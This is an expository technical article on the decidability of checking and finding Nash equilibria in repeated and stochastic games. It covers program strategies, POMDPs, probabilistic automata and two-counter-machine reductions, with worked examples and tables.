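The check becomes decidable if the game ends after a fixed number of rounds N and the programs always output an action. In the game with actions A and B, only the first N steps of M can then affect the outcome, and the algorithm can run them. In general, there are finitely many histories of up to N rounds, so the algorithm can run each program on every history and find each agent's best response by working backwards from the last round.

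Megiddo and Wigderson (1986), in *On Play by Means of Computing Machines*, studied finitely repeated games in which the strategies are Turing machines. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, with a finite program and unlimited storage. According to Chen, Tang and Wang (2017), in *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines*, they showed that one Turing machine can easily compute a best response to another in these games.

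The exact check is still undecidable if the game continues for another round with probability γ, even though such a game ends with probability 1. The game may last longer than any number of rounds fixed in advance. Its expected payoffs equal the discounted sums up to a constant factor, so the check is the same as for discounted sums.

The condition that programs always answer matters too. In a one-round game with the same rewards, agent 2's program could run M to completion before playing R. If a program that never answers counts as playing L, then "always A" is part of an equilibrium exactly when M never halts, even with only one round.

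Chen and colleagues point out that no algorithm can decide whether a program always halts. They therefore stop every program after a set number of steps and treat a missing answer as defection. This makes the best-response problem decidable, but it can still be hard. For some polynomial time limits, it is NP-complete to decide whether any strategy can earn at least a given total against such a program in a repeated prisoner's dilemma of fixed length. In their proof, the program reads the other agent's opening moves as true-or-false values for the variables of a logical formula. It cooperates afterwards only if those values make the formula true, so finding a good reply requires finding such values.

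### Programs that no program can best answer

The classical results on infinitely repeated games concern whether every program has a best response that another program can carry out, which is a different problem. In the game with actions A and B, finding a best response is trivial because "always B" is one whether or not M halts.

Knoblauch's *Computable Strategies for Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1994) shows that when payoffs are judged by their long-run average, some programs have no best response that a program can carry out. Fortnow and Whang's *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* describes two examples from this work. One program has no best response at all, and the other has a best response, but no program can carry it out.

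*A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (Dargaj and Simonsen, 2020) gives a simple program of the former kind. In the prisoner's dilemma, the program defects until the other agent first defects, in round t, and from then on it defects only in every (t + 1)th round. An agent that always defects from round t onwards averages (1 + 5t)/(t + 1) per round. This is 3 for t = 1, 4.6 for t = 9 and 4.96 for t = 99, so the agent always does better by waiting longer to defect, but if it never defects, it averages 0.

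A program of the other kind takes more work. Suppose we number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and run each on its own number. Some output 0, some output something else, and some never halt. No program S can take any program's number and always output 0 or 1, giving 1 if that program outputs 0 and 0 if it outputs something else. This is true even if either answer is allowed for programs that never halt. If such an S existed and output 0 on its own number, it should have output 1, and if it output 1, it should have output 0.

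Dargaj and Simonsen use this fact to design tests, which take place in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. In the prisoner's dilemma, a version of their construction runs as follows:

- Agent 2 starts by cooperating. Round 2ᵗ is a test about program number t.
- Agent 1 passes by cooperating if program t outputs 0 on its own number, and by defecting if it outputs something else. If program t never halts, either move passes.
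- Agent 2 simulates all the programs in the background. Whenever one halts, agent 2 looks up agent 1's move in the corresponding test.
- If that move was wrong, or if agent 1 ever defects outside a test, agent 2 defects forever.

An agent that passes every test and otherwise cooperates averages 3, because the tests become so rare that they don't affect the average. Once agent 2 starts defecting forever, agent 1 can average at most 1, so the best response is to pass every test. But if a program could do this, we could construct S by simulating the play up to round 2ᵗ and outputting 1 if agent 1 cooperates there and 0 if it defects. Since S can't exist, every program for agent 1 eventually fails a test.

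Dargaj and Simonsen consider agents scored by their long-run average payoff. They prove that agent 2 has a program to which agent 1 has a best response, but no computable one, exactly when some action of agent 2 prevents agent 1 from earning its highest possible one-round payoff. This condition holds in the prisoner's dilemma, because agent 1 can earn its highest payoff, 5, only if agent 2 cooperates. It doesn't hold in rock-paper-scissors, because every action can be beaten, and an agent facing a known program can compute the program's next move and play the action that beats it.

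Allowing approximate best responses doesn't remove the problem under the long-run average, even if the fixed program computes its moves quickly. Fortnow and Whang construct a polynomial-time program for a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0. Some policy averages 4 against it, but no program averages more than 2.5. It checks whether any given program would have produced the other agent's moves, and whenever it finds a match, it defects for about as long as the game has lasted. An agent that runs a program triggers this punishment infinitely often, but a policy that no program can compute can avoid it.

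*Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* (Nachbar and Zame, 1996) proves that discounted games can also have programs with no computable best response. Dargaj and Simonsen say that this result covers a class of games resembling the prisoner's dilemma, and that its strategies form subgame-perfect equilibria. *Discounted Repeated Games Having Computable Strategies with No Computable Best Response* (2022) argues that subgame perfection is essential, because a self-interested player would otherwise have no reason to use the program.

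For a fixed discount factor γ, a program can get arbitrarily close to a best response, though an exact one may be uncomputable. The program can simulate its opponent for T rounds, find the best sequence of actions for those rounds, and do anything afterwards. If payoffs are between 0 and 1, its total payoff is at most γᵀ below that of a best response. Fortnow and Whang extend their negative results to discounted games, but they study the limit as γ approaches 1, where the required T grows without bound.

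None of these results by itself makes the checking problem undecidable. If agent 2's program has no computable best response, no profile containing it is an equilibrium, so the correct answer for that program is always "no". Checking can also be undecidable in a game where every program has a computable best response. Suppose two agents each choose heads or tails in each round, and both earn 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. An agent can best respond to any program by computing its next move and matching it. But if agent 1 always plays heads, and agent 2 plays heads until M halts and tails afterwards, the profile is an equilibrium exactly when M never halts.

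The classical results matter for which deviations should count. Suppose agent 1 always defects against the program that sets tests. Both agents average 1, and agent 2 can't do better. Agent 1 could average 3 by passing every test, but no program can do that, and every program averages at most 1. The profile is therefore an equilibrium if deviations must be programs, but not if agent 1 may use any policy. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2013) goes further and counts only deviations that a polynomial-time machine can carry out. Such restrictions can turn a failing profile into an equilibrium, but they don't make the checking problem decidable, because agent 1 can still play "always B".

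## What changes when agents cannot see the whole state?

The check for finite-memory policies works because a deviating agent can see the state and work out the other agents' modes. But in many systems, an agent sees only a signal about the state, such as a noisy sensor reading or its own hand of cards. Once the other agents' policies are fixed, the deviating agent faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP whose agent sees only such signals. Best responses in a POMDP are so hard to compute that no algorithm can check every memoryless profile against all deviations.

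### Beliefs in place of states

An agent in a POMDP can summarise everything it has seen and done in a belief, which gives a probability b(q) for each hidden state q. Write T(o, q | q′, a) for the probability that action a in state q′ produces the signal o and leads to state q. After the agent takes action a and receives signal o, its new belief is

b_new(q) = Σ_q′ b(q′) · T(o, q | q′, a) / Σ_q″ Σ_q′ b(q′) · T(o, q″ | q′, a).

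*Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) discusses a standard example in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors and the agent can listen before opening one. Suppose listening identifies the tiger's door correctly 80% of the time. If the agent initially assigns probability 0.5 to the tiger being on the left and keeps hearing it there, that probability rises to 0.8, then to 0.64/0.68 ≈ 0.941, then to about 0.985. It approaches 1 without reaching it, so even two hidden states can produce infinitely many beliefs.

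A belief contains all the information the agent needs, so we can treat the POMDP as an MDP whose states are beliefs. The Bellman equations still hold, but there is now one for every belief, so the linear program that solved the finite MDP would need infinitely many variables.

### Which values an algorithm can compute

Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* that no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP and every threshold, whether some policy earns more than the threshold. They published a full version in 2003. The theorem covers discounted and undiscounted total rewards, long-run averages, and the probability of avoiding bad states.

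Their 1999 abstract extends the results to approximation, but this can't be right for discounted rewards. As with arbitrary programs, late rewards count for so little that an algorithm can ignore them and solve a problem with a fixed number of rounds. Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026) state in *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* that an algorithm can approximate the best discounted sum to any precision, but none can always decide whether it exceeds a given threshold. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) shows that no algorithm can even approximate the best long-run average. For the best probability of reaching a goal, Fijalkow and colleagues note that no algorithm can guarantee an approximation even to within 1/3.

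| What the agent maximises | Comparing the best value with a threshold | Approximating the best value |
|---|---|---|
| Total over a fixed number of rounds | decidable | decidable |
| Discounted sum | undecidable | possible to any precision |
| Long-run average | undecidable | impossible |
| Probability of ever reaching a goal | undecidable | impossible |
| Probability of never entering a bad state | undecidable | possible to any precision |

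Some questions about reaching a goal remain decidable. An algorithm can determine whether some policy reaches the goal with probability exactly 1, but not whether policies can reach it with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

Hidden information is also less of a problem when an agent that learns the current state can never lose track of it. Fijalkow and colleagues study POMDPs with this property, in which the current state, the action and the signal together determine the next state. They prove that an algorithm can approximate the best probability of reaching a goal in every such POMDP, even though infinitely many beliefs may occur. The tiger problem belongs to this class if opening a door ends the game. The class also includes play against an agent that secretly picks one of several finite-memory policies before play begins, provided that the deviating agent sees all states and actions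 and the policies update their modes deterministically. The only hidden fact is then the other agent's choice of policy, which never changes.

### Hiding a word puzzle in a POMDP

The undecidability proof uses POMDPs whose agent sees nothing. Computer scientists call such a system a probabilistic finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a sequence of letters, called a word, and moves at random after each letter. The letters are the agent's actions, and since the agent receives no signals, a deterministic plan is a word. Some states are accepting, and A(w) is the probability that the machine is in one of them after reading the word w. The emptiness problem is to decide whether any word w has A(w) above a threshold λ.

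Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*, traces the first proof that this problem is undecidable to Nasu and Honda in 1969. The 2003 article by Madani, Hanks and Condon gives a later proof, by Condon and Lipton, in which the automaton checks the steps of a two-counter machine. A shorter proof, which Fijalkow (2017), in *Undecidability Results for Probabilistic Automata*, sets out, starts from Post's correspondence problem. An instance of that problem is a list of word pairs, such as:

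| Pair | Top word | Bottom word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 101 |
| 2 | 10 | 00 |
| 3 | 011 | 11 |

The task is to find a sequence of pairs, with repeats allowed, whose top words and bottom words spell the same string. Here the sequence 1, 3, 2, 3 works, because both rows spell 101110011. No algorithm can decide for every list whether such a sequence exists.

A three-state machine can turn a binary word into a probability. It starts in an "undecided" state. At each digit it stays undecided with probability 1/2, and otherwise it moves permanently to "yes" if the digit is 1 or to "no" if the digit is 0. After the digits 101, the probability of "yes" is 1/2 + 1/8 = 0.625, which is 0.101 in binary. A belief about three hidden states can therefore store a word of any length in a single number.

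Now let the agent's actions be the numbers of the pairs. A secret fair coin determines whether the machine reads the top words or the bottom words. It accepts on "yes" if it reads the top words, and on anything except "yes" if it reads the bottom words. Write t and u for the top and bottom words as binary fractions. The probability of accepting is

A = ½t + ½(1 − u),

which equals 1/2 exactly when t = u. (A small adjustment prevents zeros at the end of a word from causing false matches.) Finally, run two independent copies of this machine, and accept if the first copy accepts and the second doesn't. The probability of that is

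A(1 − A) = ¼ − ¼(t − u)².

If the agent enters only pair 1, then t = 0.5 and u = 0.625, and the result is about 0.246. The sequence 1, 3, 2, 3 gives exactly 0.25. An algorithm that could decide whether some non-empty sequence reaches 0.25 would therefore solve Post's problem.

In this version a solution only equals the threshold, while the emptiness problem asks for a word that exceeds it. In *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, Rote (2024) closes the gap with a bonus that shrinks as the words get longer. He writes the two binary digits as 11 and 12, reads the resulting words v and w as decimal fractions, and constructs a machine based on the expression

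−(0.v − 0.w)² + 10^(−2|v|)/99,

where |v| is the length of v. If the words are equal, only the bonus remains, so the expression is positive. If they differ, the squared difference is always larger than the bonus. For v = 11 and w = 12, for example, it is 99 times as large. After some rescaling, a positive value becomes a probability above the threshold.

### A memoryless policy that no algorithm can check

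For any POMDP and any threshold λ, we can build a game whose first round lets the agent either enter the POMDP or take an exit that pays λ and ends the game. (With discounting, the exit pays γλ, because entering delays the POMDP's rewards by one round.) Taking the exit is a memoryless policy, and it is optimal exactly when the POMDP is worth at most λ. An algorithm that could check whether this policy is optimal in every such game could therefore compare the value of any POMDP with any threshold, and Madani and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do this.

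This game has one agent, so its policy is a Nash equilibrium exactly when it is optimal. Adding any number of other agents whose payoffs are always 0 does not change the answer. Every policy in the profile is memoryless and short to write down, so the difficulty comes entirely from the deviations. When agents could see everything, checking was undecidable because the policies could be arbitrary programs.

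For discounted rewards, a direct construction from the automaton shows why the exact check is undecidable but a tolerance helps. Give the agent an extra action, "stop", which earns 1 − λ if the machine is in an accepting state and −λ if it isn't. If the agent enters a word w of n letters and then stops, its expected discounted reward is

γⁿ(A(w) − λ).

Never stopping earns 0, so it serves as the exit. Discounting can shrink the gain from a good word, one with A(w) above λ, but can't change its sign, so never stopping is optimal exactly when no good word exists. If the shortest good word is very long, however, the gain is tiny, and a check with a tolerance can ignore it.

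Rote proves that emptiness is undecidable for a single automaton with seven states, when the only input is the probability of starting in each state. If we use that automaton here, no algorithm can correctly decide for all starting probabilities whether the policy "never stop" is a Nash equilibrium, even though the game, the discount factor and the policy are otherwise fixed.

If the agent instead wants to reach a goal, and its rewards aren't discounted, even a large tolerance doesn't help. Fijalkow explains how to turn a slight advantage into near certainty. In each round, a secret fair coin puts the machine on the left or on the right, and the agent then enters some word w a total of n times. The machine survives each entry with probability x = A(w) on the left and 1 − x on the right. If the machine survives all n entries, the agent wins when the machine is on the left and loses when it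 is on the right. If the machine fails at any point, a new round begins.

The odds of winning rather than losing are xⁿ to (1 − x)ⁿ. For x = 0.6 and n = 10, that is about 58 to 1. If some word has A(w) above 1/2, the agent can bring its probability of winning as close to 1 as it likes by making n large and playing enough rounds. If no such word exists, the machine is always at least as likely to be on the right as on the left, so the agent wins with probability at most 1/2. Suppose the agent can also take an exit with a payoff of 0.5. Taking it forfeits either almost 0.5 or nothing, and no algorithm can always determine which. Checking for an ε-Nash equilibrium is therefore undecidable here even with ε = 0.4.

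Allowing only deviations with finite memory doesn't change any of these answers. If a word w of n letters makes a deviation profitable in the game with "stop", an agent can carry out that deviation with n + 1 modes, one for each letter and one for stopping. The check remains undecidable because n has no upper limit. Trying longer and longer words will eventually find a profitable deviation if one exists, but no algorithm can confirm every equilibrium.

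### Hidden memory modes

A deviating agent can face a POMDP even when every agent sees the state of the game and everyone's actions. Its decision problem also includes the other agents' modes, which can remain hidden from it when their policies update memory at random.

In the following game, agent 2's policy can simulate any probabilistic automaton, using one mode per automaton state. In each round, agent 1 publicly chooses a letter or "stop", while agent 2 plays "wait" whatever its mode. After each letter, agent 2 updates its mode according to the automaton's transition probabilities. After "stop", there is a final round in which agent 2 plays "yes" if its mode is accepting and "no" otherwise. Agent 1 earns 1 − λ for a "yes" and −λ for a "no", and agent 2 always earns 0.

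Agent 1 can see everything except agent 2's mode, and "wait" reveals nothing about that mode, so agent 1 faces the same problem as the blind agent. If agent 1's policy is to choose the same letter forever, the profile is a Nash equilibrium exactly when the automaton accepts no word with probability above λ. No algorithm can therefore check all profiles of this kind, even though both policies have finite memory.

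The finite-memory check avoids this problem by requiring the current mode, the state and the actions to determine the next mode. *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (Rajasekaran and Vardi, 2026) builds a similar requirement into its definition of a policy. A policy may choose actions at random, which is harmless because every agent sees the result, but it must update its memory deterministically.

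Another solution is to make the memory visible. *Bounded-Memory Strategies in Partial-Information Games* (Bose, Ibsen-Jensen and Totzke, 2024) distinguishes private memory, which only its owner can see, from public memory, which all agents can see. If the other agents' modes are public and the state is visible, the deviating agent again faces an ordinary finite MDP, even if the modes change at random. It needs no memory of its own, because the state and the public modes contain all the information it needs.

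### Limiting the deviating agent's memory

Bose and colleagues also study games in which the state stays hidden. They limit each agent i to bᵢ modes. A profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium relative to these limits if every policy respects its agent's limit and no agent can gain more than ε by switching to another policy within its limit. Policies may randomise both actions and memory updates. Payoffs are long-run averages, which include the probability of reaching a goal as a special case.

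A limit on modes still leaves infinitely many deviations, because a policy can use any probabilities. Testing only the deterministic ones isn't enough. The agent that wants to visit both places A and B fails with every deterministic memoryless policy but succeeds with probability 1 if it flips a coin each time.

What the limit does guarantee is that a policy is a fixed-length list of numbers, namely the probabilities of each action and each new mode. Bose and colleagues use this to write the existence of an equilibrium as a formula about real numbers, of a kind that an algorithm can always decide. In outline, it reads:

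there is a profile σ such that, for every agent i and every policy τ within agent i's limit, uᵢ(σ₋ᵢ, τ) ≤ uᵢ(σ) + ε.

They prove that, for any fixed number of agents, deciding whether such a profile exists is in PSPACE. This includes the exact case, ε = 0.

Checking a given profile is easier. Its probabilities are part of the input, so we can put them into the formula and delete "there is a profile σ". The shorter formula is a statement about every deviation, and the method that decides the full formula also decides this one.

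The same division appears in their approximation algorithm for ε greater than 0. The algorithm guesses a profile, then calls a subroutine to look for a profitable deviation. For each agent, the subroutine guesses a deviation and estimates the payoffs from deviating and from keeping to the profile, each to within ε/3. It rejects the profile if any deviation appears to gain more than 7ε/3. Every suitably encoded 2ε-Nash equilibrium passes this test, and every profile that isn't a 3ε-Nash equilibrium fails it. For profiles in between, either answer is possible. The subroutine is in NP because a profitable deviation is a short proof that the profile fails. After adjusting the tolerances, Bose and colleagues conclude that the algorithm finds an ε-Nash equilibrium relative to the limits whenever one exists with a tolerance below ε/3.

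Even if deviations must be memoryless, a decidable problem can still be hard. Bose and colleagues show this with a game based on a logical formula with n clauses, such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". The game secretly selects one clause at random. The agent then sets the variables to true or false, one per round, and sees only the round number. It wins if its choices make the secret clause true, so if they satisfy c of the n clauses, it wins with probability c/n. The highest possible probability of winning is therefore 1 if some set of choices satisfies the whole formula, and at most 1 − 1/n otherwise. Deciding which case holds is NP-hard.

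Adding an exit with reward 1 − 1/n turns this into a result about checking, because "take the exit" then passes the memoryless check exactly when no choice satisfies the formula. If the check could always be done in polynomial time, every problem in NP could be solved in polynomial time. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* similarly reports that, for discounted and average rewards, it is NP-complete to decide whether a memoryless policy (also called stationary) can achieve a given performance.

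### What the limit costs

A profile may pass the equilibrium test against deviations with b modes but fail it against deviations with b + 1 modes. Suppose an agent can exit for a reward of 0.6 or enter a short guessing game. If it enters, it sees the result of a fair coin toss. In the next round the coin is hidden, and the agent gets 1 if it names the side correctly and 0 otherwise.

| Modes allowed to the deviating agent | Most it can earn by entering | Does "take the exit" pass? |
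|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | no |

A memoryless agent sees the same blank signal whether heads or tails came up, so it can only guess. An agent with two modes can use one for heads and the other for tails, and it gains 0.4 by deviating. The pass at b = 1 is therefore a poor guide to what an agent with one more mode could do.

With a fair six-sided die instead of a coin, an agent with b modes can distinguish at most b sides, so it names the correct side with probability at most b/6. "Take the exit" passes for b = 3, where the deviating agent earns at most 0.5, and fails for b = 4, where it can earn about 0.67. With a larger die, the policy passes for larger values of b.

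If a policy fails the check at one limit b, it also fails at every higher limit. An agent with more modes can copy any policy that uses fewer, so the profitable deviation is still available. One could therefore run the check for b = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stop at the first failure.

If the policy keeps passing the bounded check as the number of modes increases, there is no general rule for when to stop. Suppose an algorithm could calculate, for every game with an exit, a number of modes large enough to reveal any profitable deviation. Running the bounded check once with that number would decide whether "take the exit" is optimal against all deviations, but no algorithm can decide that. When agents can see the state and work out one another's modes, the product of the other agents' mode counts is such a number. With hidden states, the number of modes a deviating agent may need grows faster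 than any function a computer can calculate from the description of the game.

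## Why is finding an equilibrium undecidable when checking one is not?

When checking an equilibrium, the policies are already given. If they have finite memory and every agent sees the state, finding each agent's best response means solving a finite MDP. Finding an equilibrium requires searching for the policies, and a suitable equilibrium may need more memory than any limit an algorithm could calculate in advance. One can build a game in which the agents reach the desired outcome only by simulating a given computer program, one step per round. Deciding whether an equilibrium with that outcome exists then means deciding whether the program ever stops.

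### Some equilibrium always exists

Ummels and Wojtczak prove that finite turn-based games with LTL goals always have an equilibrium. An agent's value in a state is the highest probability of winning that it can guarantee from there, even if all the others work against it. The proof starts from a profile under which every agent can always expect at least its value, whatever has happened so far. It then adds the threat that if an agent deviates, all the others will switch to policies that hold it down to its value, so no agent gains by deviating. Finite memory is enough, because the agents only have to remember who deviated and run a finite policy against that agent.

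The starting profile needs to be chosen with care, because a policy that is optimal at the start may not remain optimal later. Suppose agent 0 can either stop, in which case both agents lose, or pass the move to agent 1, who decides whether agent 0 wins alone or both win. At the start, agent 1 can guarantee nothing, because agent 0 may stop. Its value is therefore 0, so letting agent 0 win alone counts as optimal. But no threat can make that policy part of an equilibrium in which agent 0 passes the move, because agent 1 would gain by letting both win. Ummels and Wojtczak point out that an earlier existence proof does not account for such cases, and they repair it by using policies that remain optimal as play goes on.

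### Asking for a particular outcome

Suppose we want an equilibrium in which agent 0 wins with probability 1. Ummels and Wojtczak prove that no algorithm can decide, for every finite turn-based stochastic game, whether one exists. This constrained existence problem is undecidable even though the condition concerns only one agent, and even if every agent's goal is just to end the game in one of certain final states. They had earlier proved this for deterministic policies in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Simple Stochastic Multiplayer Games* (2009), which left the randomised case open.

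The number of agents in the proof depends on which policies the equilibrium may use:

| Policies allowed in the equilibrium | Agents in the 2011 proof |
|---|---|
| any | 10 |
| any deterministic | 9 |
| finite-memory | 14 |
| deterministic finite-memory | 13 |

Later papers quote 9, 13 or 14 agents, depending on which of these results they mean.

The four rows are different problems, because a game can have a suitable equilibrium in one class of policies and none in another. In one of Ummels and Wojtczak's examples, two agents can each leave the game before agent 0 moves, which makes agent 0 lose. If both stay, agent 0 is certain to win and chooses which of them wins as well. Both are willing to stay if agent 0 tosses a fair coin, but if it chooses deterministically, one of them is certain to lose and would rather leave.

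### A counter stored in a probability

The proof translates any two-counter machine into a game in which each round stands for one step of the machine. Agent 0 has to keep track of the two counters, and eight other agents act as watchers. A round goes as follows:

1. The watchers on duty can each leave the game. If one does, the game ends and agent 0 loses.
2. If they all stay, a random move ends the round. With probability 1/4 the play enters a small group of states, or gadget, that tests counter 1. With probability 1/4 it enters a gadget for counter 2. Otherwise it goes on to the machine's next instruction and a new round.
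3. The game ends inside the gadgets. Agent 0 always wins there, but its moves affect which watchers win.

A gadget contains a loop that agent 0 can go round as often as it likes. Each trip ends the game with probability 1/2. To show that a counter has the value i, agent 0 goes round i times and then takes the way out, which the play reaches with probability

c = 1/2ⁱ.

The values 0, 1, 2 and 3 therefore correspond to c = 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The counter's value is stored only in agent 0's policy, as the number of trips agent 0 would make if the play entered the gadget now. Because no state of the game records this number, the game can stay finite while the counters grow without limit.

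### How the option to leave forces correct updates

Each counter has one pair of watchers, A and B, for even rounds and another pair for odd rounds. A gets 1/3 by leaving, and B gets 1/6. If the game ends in a gadget for their counter, exactly one of the two wins. From a round they watch, the game ends in such a gadget with probability 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2, so their chances of winning add up to 1/2.

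The payoffs for leaving also add up to 1/2. If A's chance is below 1/3, A gains by leaving. If it is above 1/3, B's chance is below 1/6, so B gains by leaving. In an equilibrium where agent 0 wins with probability 1, nobody ever leaves, so A's chance must be exactly 1/3 in every round that A watches.

Write a for A's chance in the current round, a″ for its chance two rounds later, and p for the probability that A wins in this round's gadget or the next one's. The game lasts two more rounds with probability 1/4, so

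a = p + a″/4.

If a and a″ are both 1/3, then p = 1/3 − 1/12 = 1/4. Conversely, if p is 1/4 in every round that A watches, then a must be 1/3, because any difference from 1/3 would quadruple every two rounds. Starting from 0.34, for example, A's chance would have to become 0.36, 0.44, 0.76 and then 2.04, which is not a probability.

The equilibrium condition therefore comes down to p = 1/4, and p depends only on the values of c in two consecutive rounds. Suppose the machine's next instruction adds one to the counter. Call the current value c and the next value c′. The play enters this round's gadget with probability 1/4, and A then wins with probability 1 − c/4. It enters the next round's gadget with probability 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, and A then wins with probability c′. Together,

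p = ¼(1 − c/4) + ⅛c′ = ¼ − c/16 + c′/8.

This equals 1/4 exactly when c′ = c/2, which means that agent 0 makes exactly one more trip round the loop than before.

For example, let the counter go from 2 to 3, so that c = 1/4. The table shows what happens if agent 0 gets this one update right or wrong and makes every later update correctly:

| New counter value | c′ | p | A's chance | B's chance | Who gains by leaving? |
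|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (correct) | 1/8 | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.167 | nobody |
| 2 (too low) | 1/4 | 0.266 | 0.349 | 0.151 | B |
| 4 (too high) | 1/16 | 0.242 | 0.326 | 0.174 | A |

Other instructions use the same balance with different gadgets. If the counter should stay the same, A wins in the next round's gadget with probability c′/2, which forces c′ = c. If the counter should go down by one, A wins there with probability c′/4, which forces c′ = 2c. When the machine finds that a counter is zero, the next gadget has no loop, so c′ is 1, and the balance holds only if c is also 1.

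Agent 0 can't avoid this by randomising. Random choices could give c any value between 0 and 1, but the first value is fixed at 1 and the equations determine every later one.

### Why the equilibrium exists exactly when the machine runs forever

At a test for zero, agent 1 chooses between the branch for "zero" and the branch that subtracts one. Agent 0 doesn't make this choice because it wins in every gadget, so it might be willing to mix the two branches at random. Ummels and Wojtczak set the payoffs so that agent 1 would win with probability at least 1/4 after the "zero" branch and at most 1/6 after the other. Agent 1 therefore never mixes them in an equilibrium where agent 0 is certain to win. Agent 1 also can't profit from falsely choosing "zero", because the watchers would then leave and agent 1 would get nothing.

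Suppose the machine runs forever. Agent 0 can make exactly as many trips round each loop as the counters require, while agent 1 chooses the correct branches and the watchers stay. The play ends in some gadget with probability 1, so agent 0 wins with probability 1. Every watcher's chance of winning equals its payoff for leaving, and nobody else can gain by deviating, so this is an equilibrium.

Now suppose the machine halts after T steps. In any equilibrium where agent 0 wins with probability 1, the agents must follow the machine's run exactly. With probability 1/2ᵀ, play lasts long enough to reach the halt instruction, where agent 0 loses. This contradicts the assumption that agent 0 wins with probability 1, so no such equilibrium exists.

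An algorithm that decides constrained existence would therefore also decide whether a given two-counter machine runs forever. That problem is not even semi-decidable, so no procedure can confirm every "yes" answer to constrained existence.

When the machine runs forever, a program can carry out the equilibrium policy by simulating the machine. An algorithm that lists all programs would eventually reach the right ones, but it cannot always identify them, because checking whether an arbitrary program is an equilibrium is also undecidable.

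### Fewer agents

Most of the ten agents are watchers, so later authors have tried to reuse them. *On Pure Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Games* (Das, Krishna and colleagues, 2015) uses the same four watchers for both counters. Agent 0, who also chooses the branches, brings the total to five agents.

With shared watchers, an error in one counter can hide an error in the other. Suppose neither counter should change, but agent 0 raises counter 1 from 1 to 2 and lowers counter 2 from 2 to 1. If both counters use powers of 1/2, the first error changes c by −1/4 and the second by +1/4, so a watcher who sees only the total notices nothing. Das and colleagues store the second counter in powers of 1/3 instead, so the second error becomes 1/3 − 1/9 = 2/9, which doesn't cancel the −1/4. A non-zero difference between powers of 1/2 cannot cancel a non-zero difference between powers of 1/3. This method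 requires deterministic policies, because an agent that randomises isn't restricted to exact powers.

Hyland and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the five-player proof, write that it has some issues and offer a different proof with three agents. In their proof, a single agent A and a single agent B each watch both counters in both even and odd rounds. The goals are LTL formulas. A's goal is that whenever the play passes a state marked for even rounds, it eventually reaches a final state with the matching mark, and likewise for odd rounds. Agent 0's goal is that the machine never halts. Their theorem is that E-Nash, the constrained existence problem with an LTL condition, is undecidable for turn-based games with three agents and deterministic policies.

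As printed, their proof has gaps too. A wins only if both the even and the odd part of its goal hold, but the proof calculates the probability of each part separately and treats that as A's payoff. It also gives the chance of winning two rounds later a weight of 1/3, but the game as drawn continues with probability 1/2 per round, so the weight should be 1/4. The claim that three agents are enough is therefore less secure than the undecidability itself, which the ten-player proof establishes. Das and colleagues mention separate support from Bouyer and co-workers for a three-player result, but in games where agents move simultaneously and see the state but not one another's actions.

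### Where the difficulty comes from

The ten-player proof needs payoffs such as 1/3 and 1/6, which lie between certain loss and certain victory. *Decision Problems for Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Games* (2009) notes that undecidability depends on these intermediate payoffs. If the condition instead specifies which agents must win with probability 1 and which must lose with probability 1, an algorithm can always decide whether such an equilibrium exists.

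Ummels and Wojtczak's algorithm for this case first removes every state in which one of the intended losers could guarantee itself some chance of winning. It then treats all the agents as one and solves an MDP to check whether they could produce the desired outcome within the remaining states. If they can, adding threats makes their joint plan an equilibrium, because the winners have nothing to gain by deviating, and if a loser deviates, the others can keep its probability of winning at 0. Finite memory is always enough here, so agent 0 can't be made to count forever.

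Undecidability also depends on randomness, which can come from the game or the policies. Brice explains that constrained existence is undecidable even in games without chance if the policies may randomise and the final states can have payoffs other than 0 and 1. When all payoffs are 0 or 1, chance in the game is enough to make the problem undecidable, even if the policies are deterministic. Hyland and colleagues note that their problem becomes decidable when the game has no chance. Their policies are deterministic, so no randomness remains in that case.

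The theorem also covers only some kinds of payoff and game. Ummels and Wojtczak's 2009 paper extends its negative results to long-run averages but leaves discounted rewards open. For concurrent games, in which agents move simultaneously, Das and colleagues report a result by Ummels and Wojtczak that even whether any equilibrium exists is undecidable when payoffs depend on the final state.

### An outcome that requires infinite memory

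For example, a machine runs forever if its only instruction adds one to counter 1 and then repeats. The corresponding game therefore has an equilibrium in which agent 0 wins with probability 1. In round n of any such equilibrium, counting from round 0, agent 0 must make exactly n trips round the loop, so c must be 1/2ⁿ. A finite-memory profile can produce only finitely many values of c, because c depends only on the state and the agents' current modes. Every such equilibrium therefore needs infinite memory.

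Ummels and Wojtczak strengthen this example by adding an eleventh agent, who moves first. This agent can either take a certain win, which leaves everyone else with nothing, or start the counting game, in which it wins whenever agent 0 wins. In equilibrium, it starts the counting game only if agent 0 is certain to win that game. The larger game has finite-memory equilibria, as the existence theorem guarantees, but in all of them the eleventh agent takes its certain win, so agent 0 has no chance of winning. With infinite memory, there is an equilibrium in which agent 0 wins with probability 1.

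The same addition works for any two-counter machine and makes further questions undecidable. Agent 0 has some chance of winning in at least one equilibrium of the larger game exactly when the machine runs forever, so no algorithm can decide whether agent 0 is certain to lose in every equilibrium. Hyland and colleagues use the name A-Nash for problems that ask whether a property holds in all equilibria.

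### Why restricting the search to finite memory doesn't help

The problem remains undecidable even if we search only for finite-memory equilibria, as we might, since physical computers have finite memory. But the proof has to work the other way round, so that a suitable equilibrium exists exactly when the machine halts.

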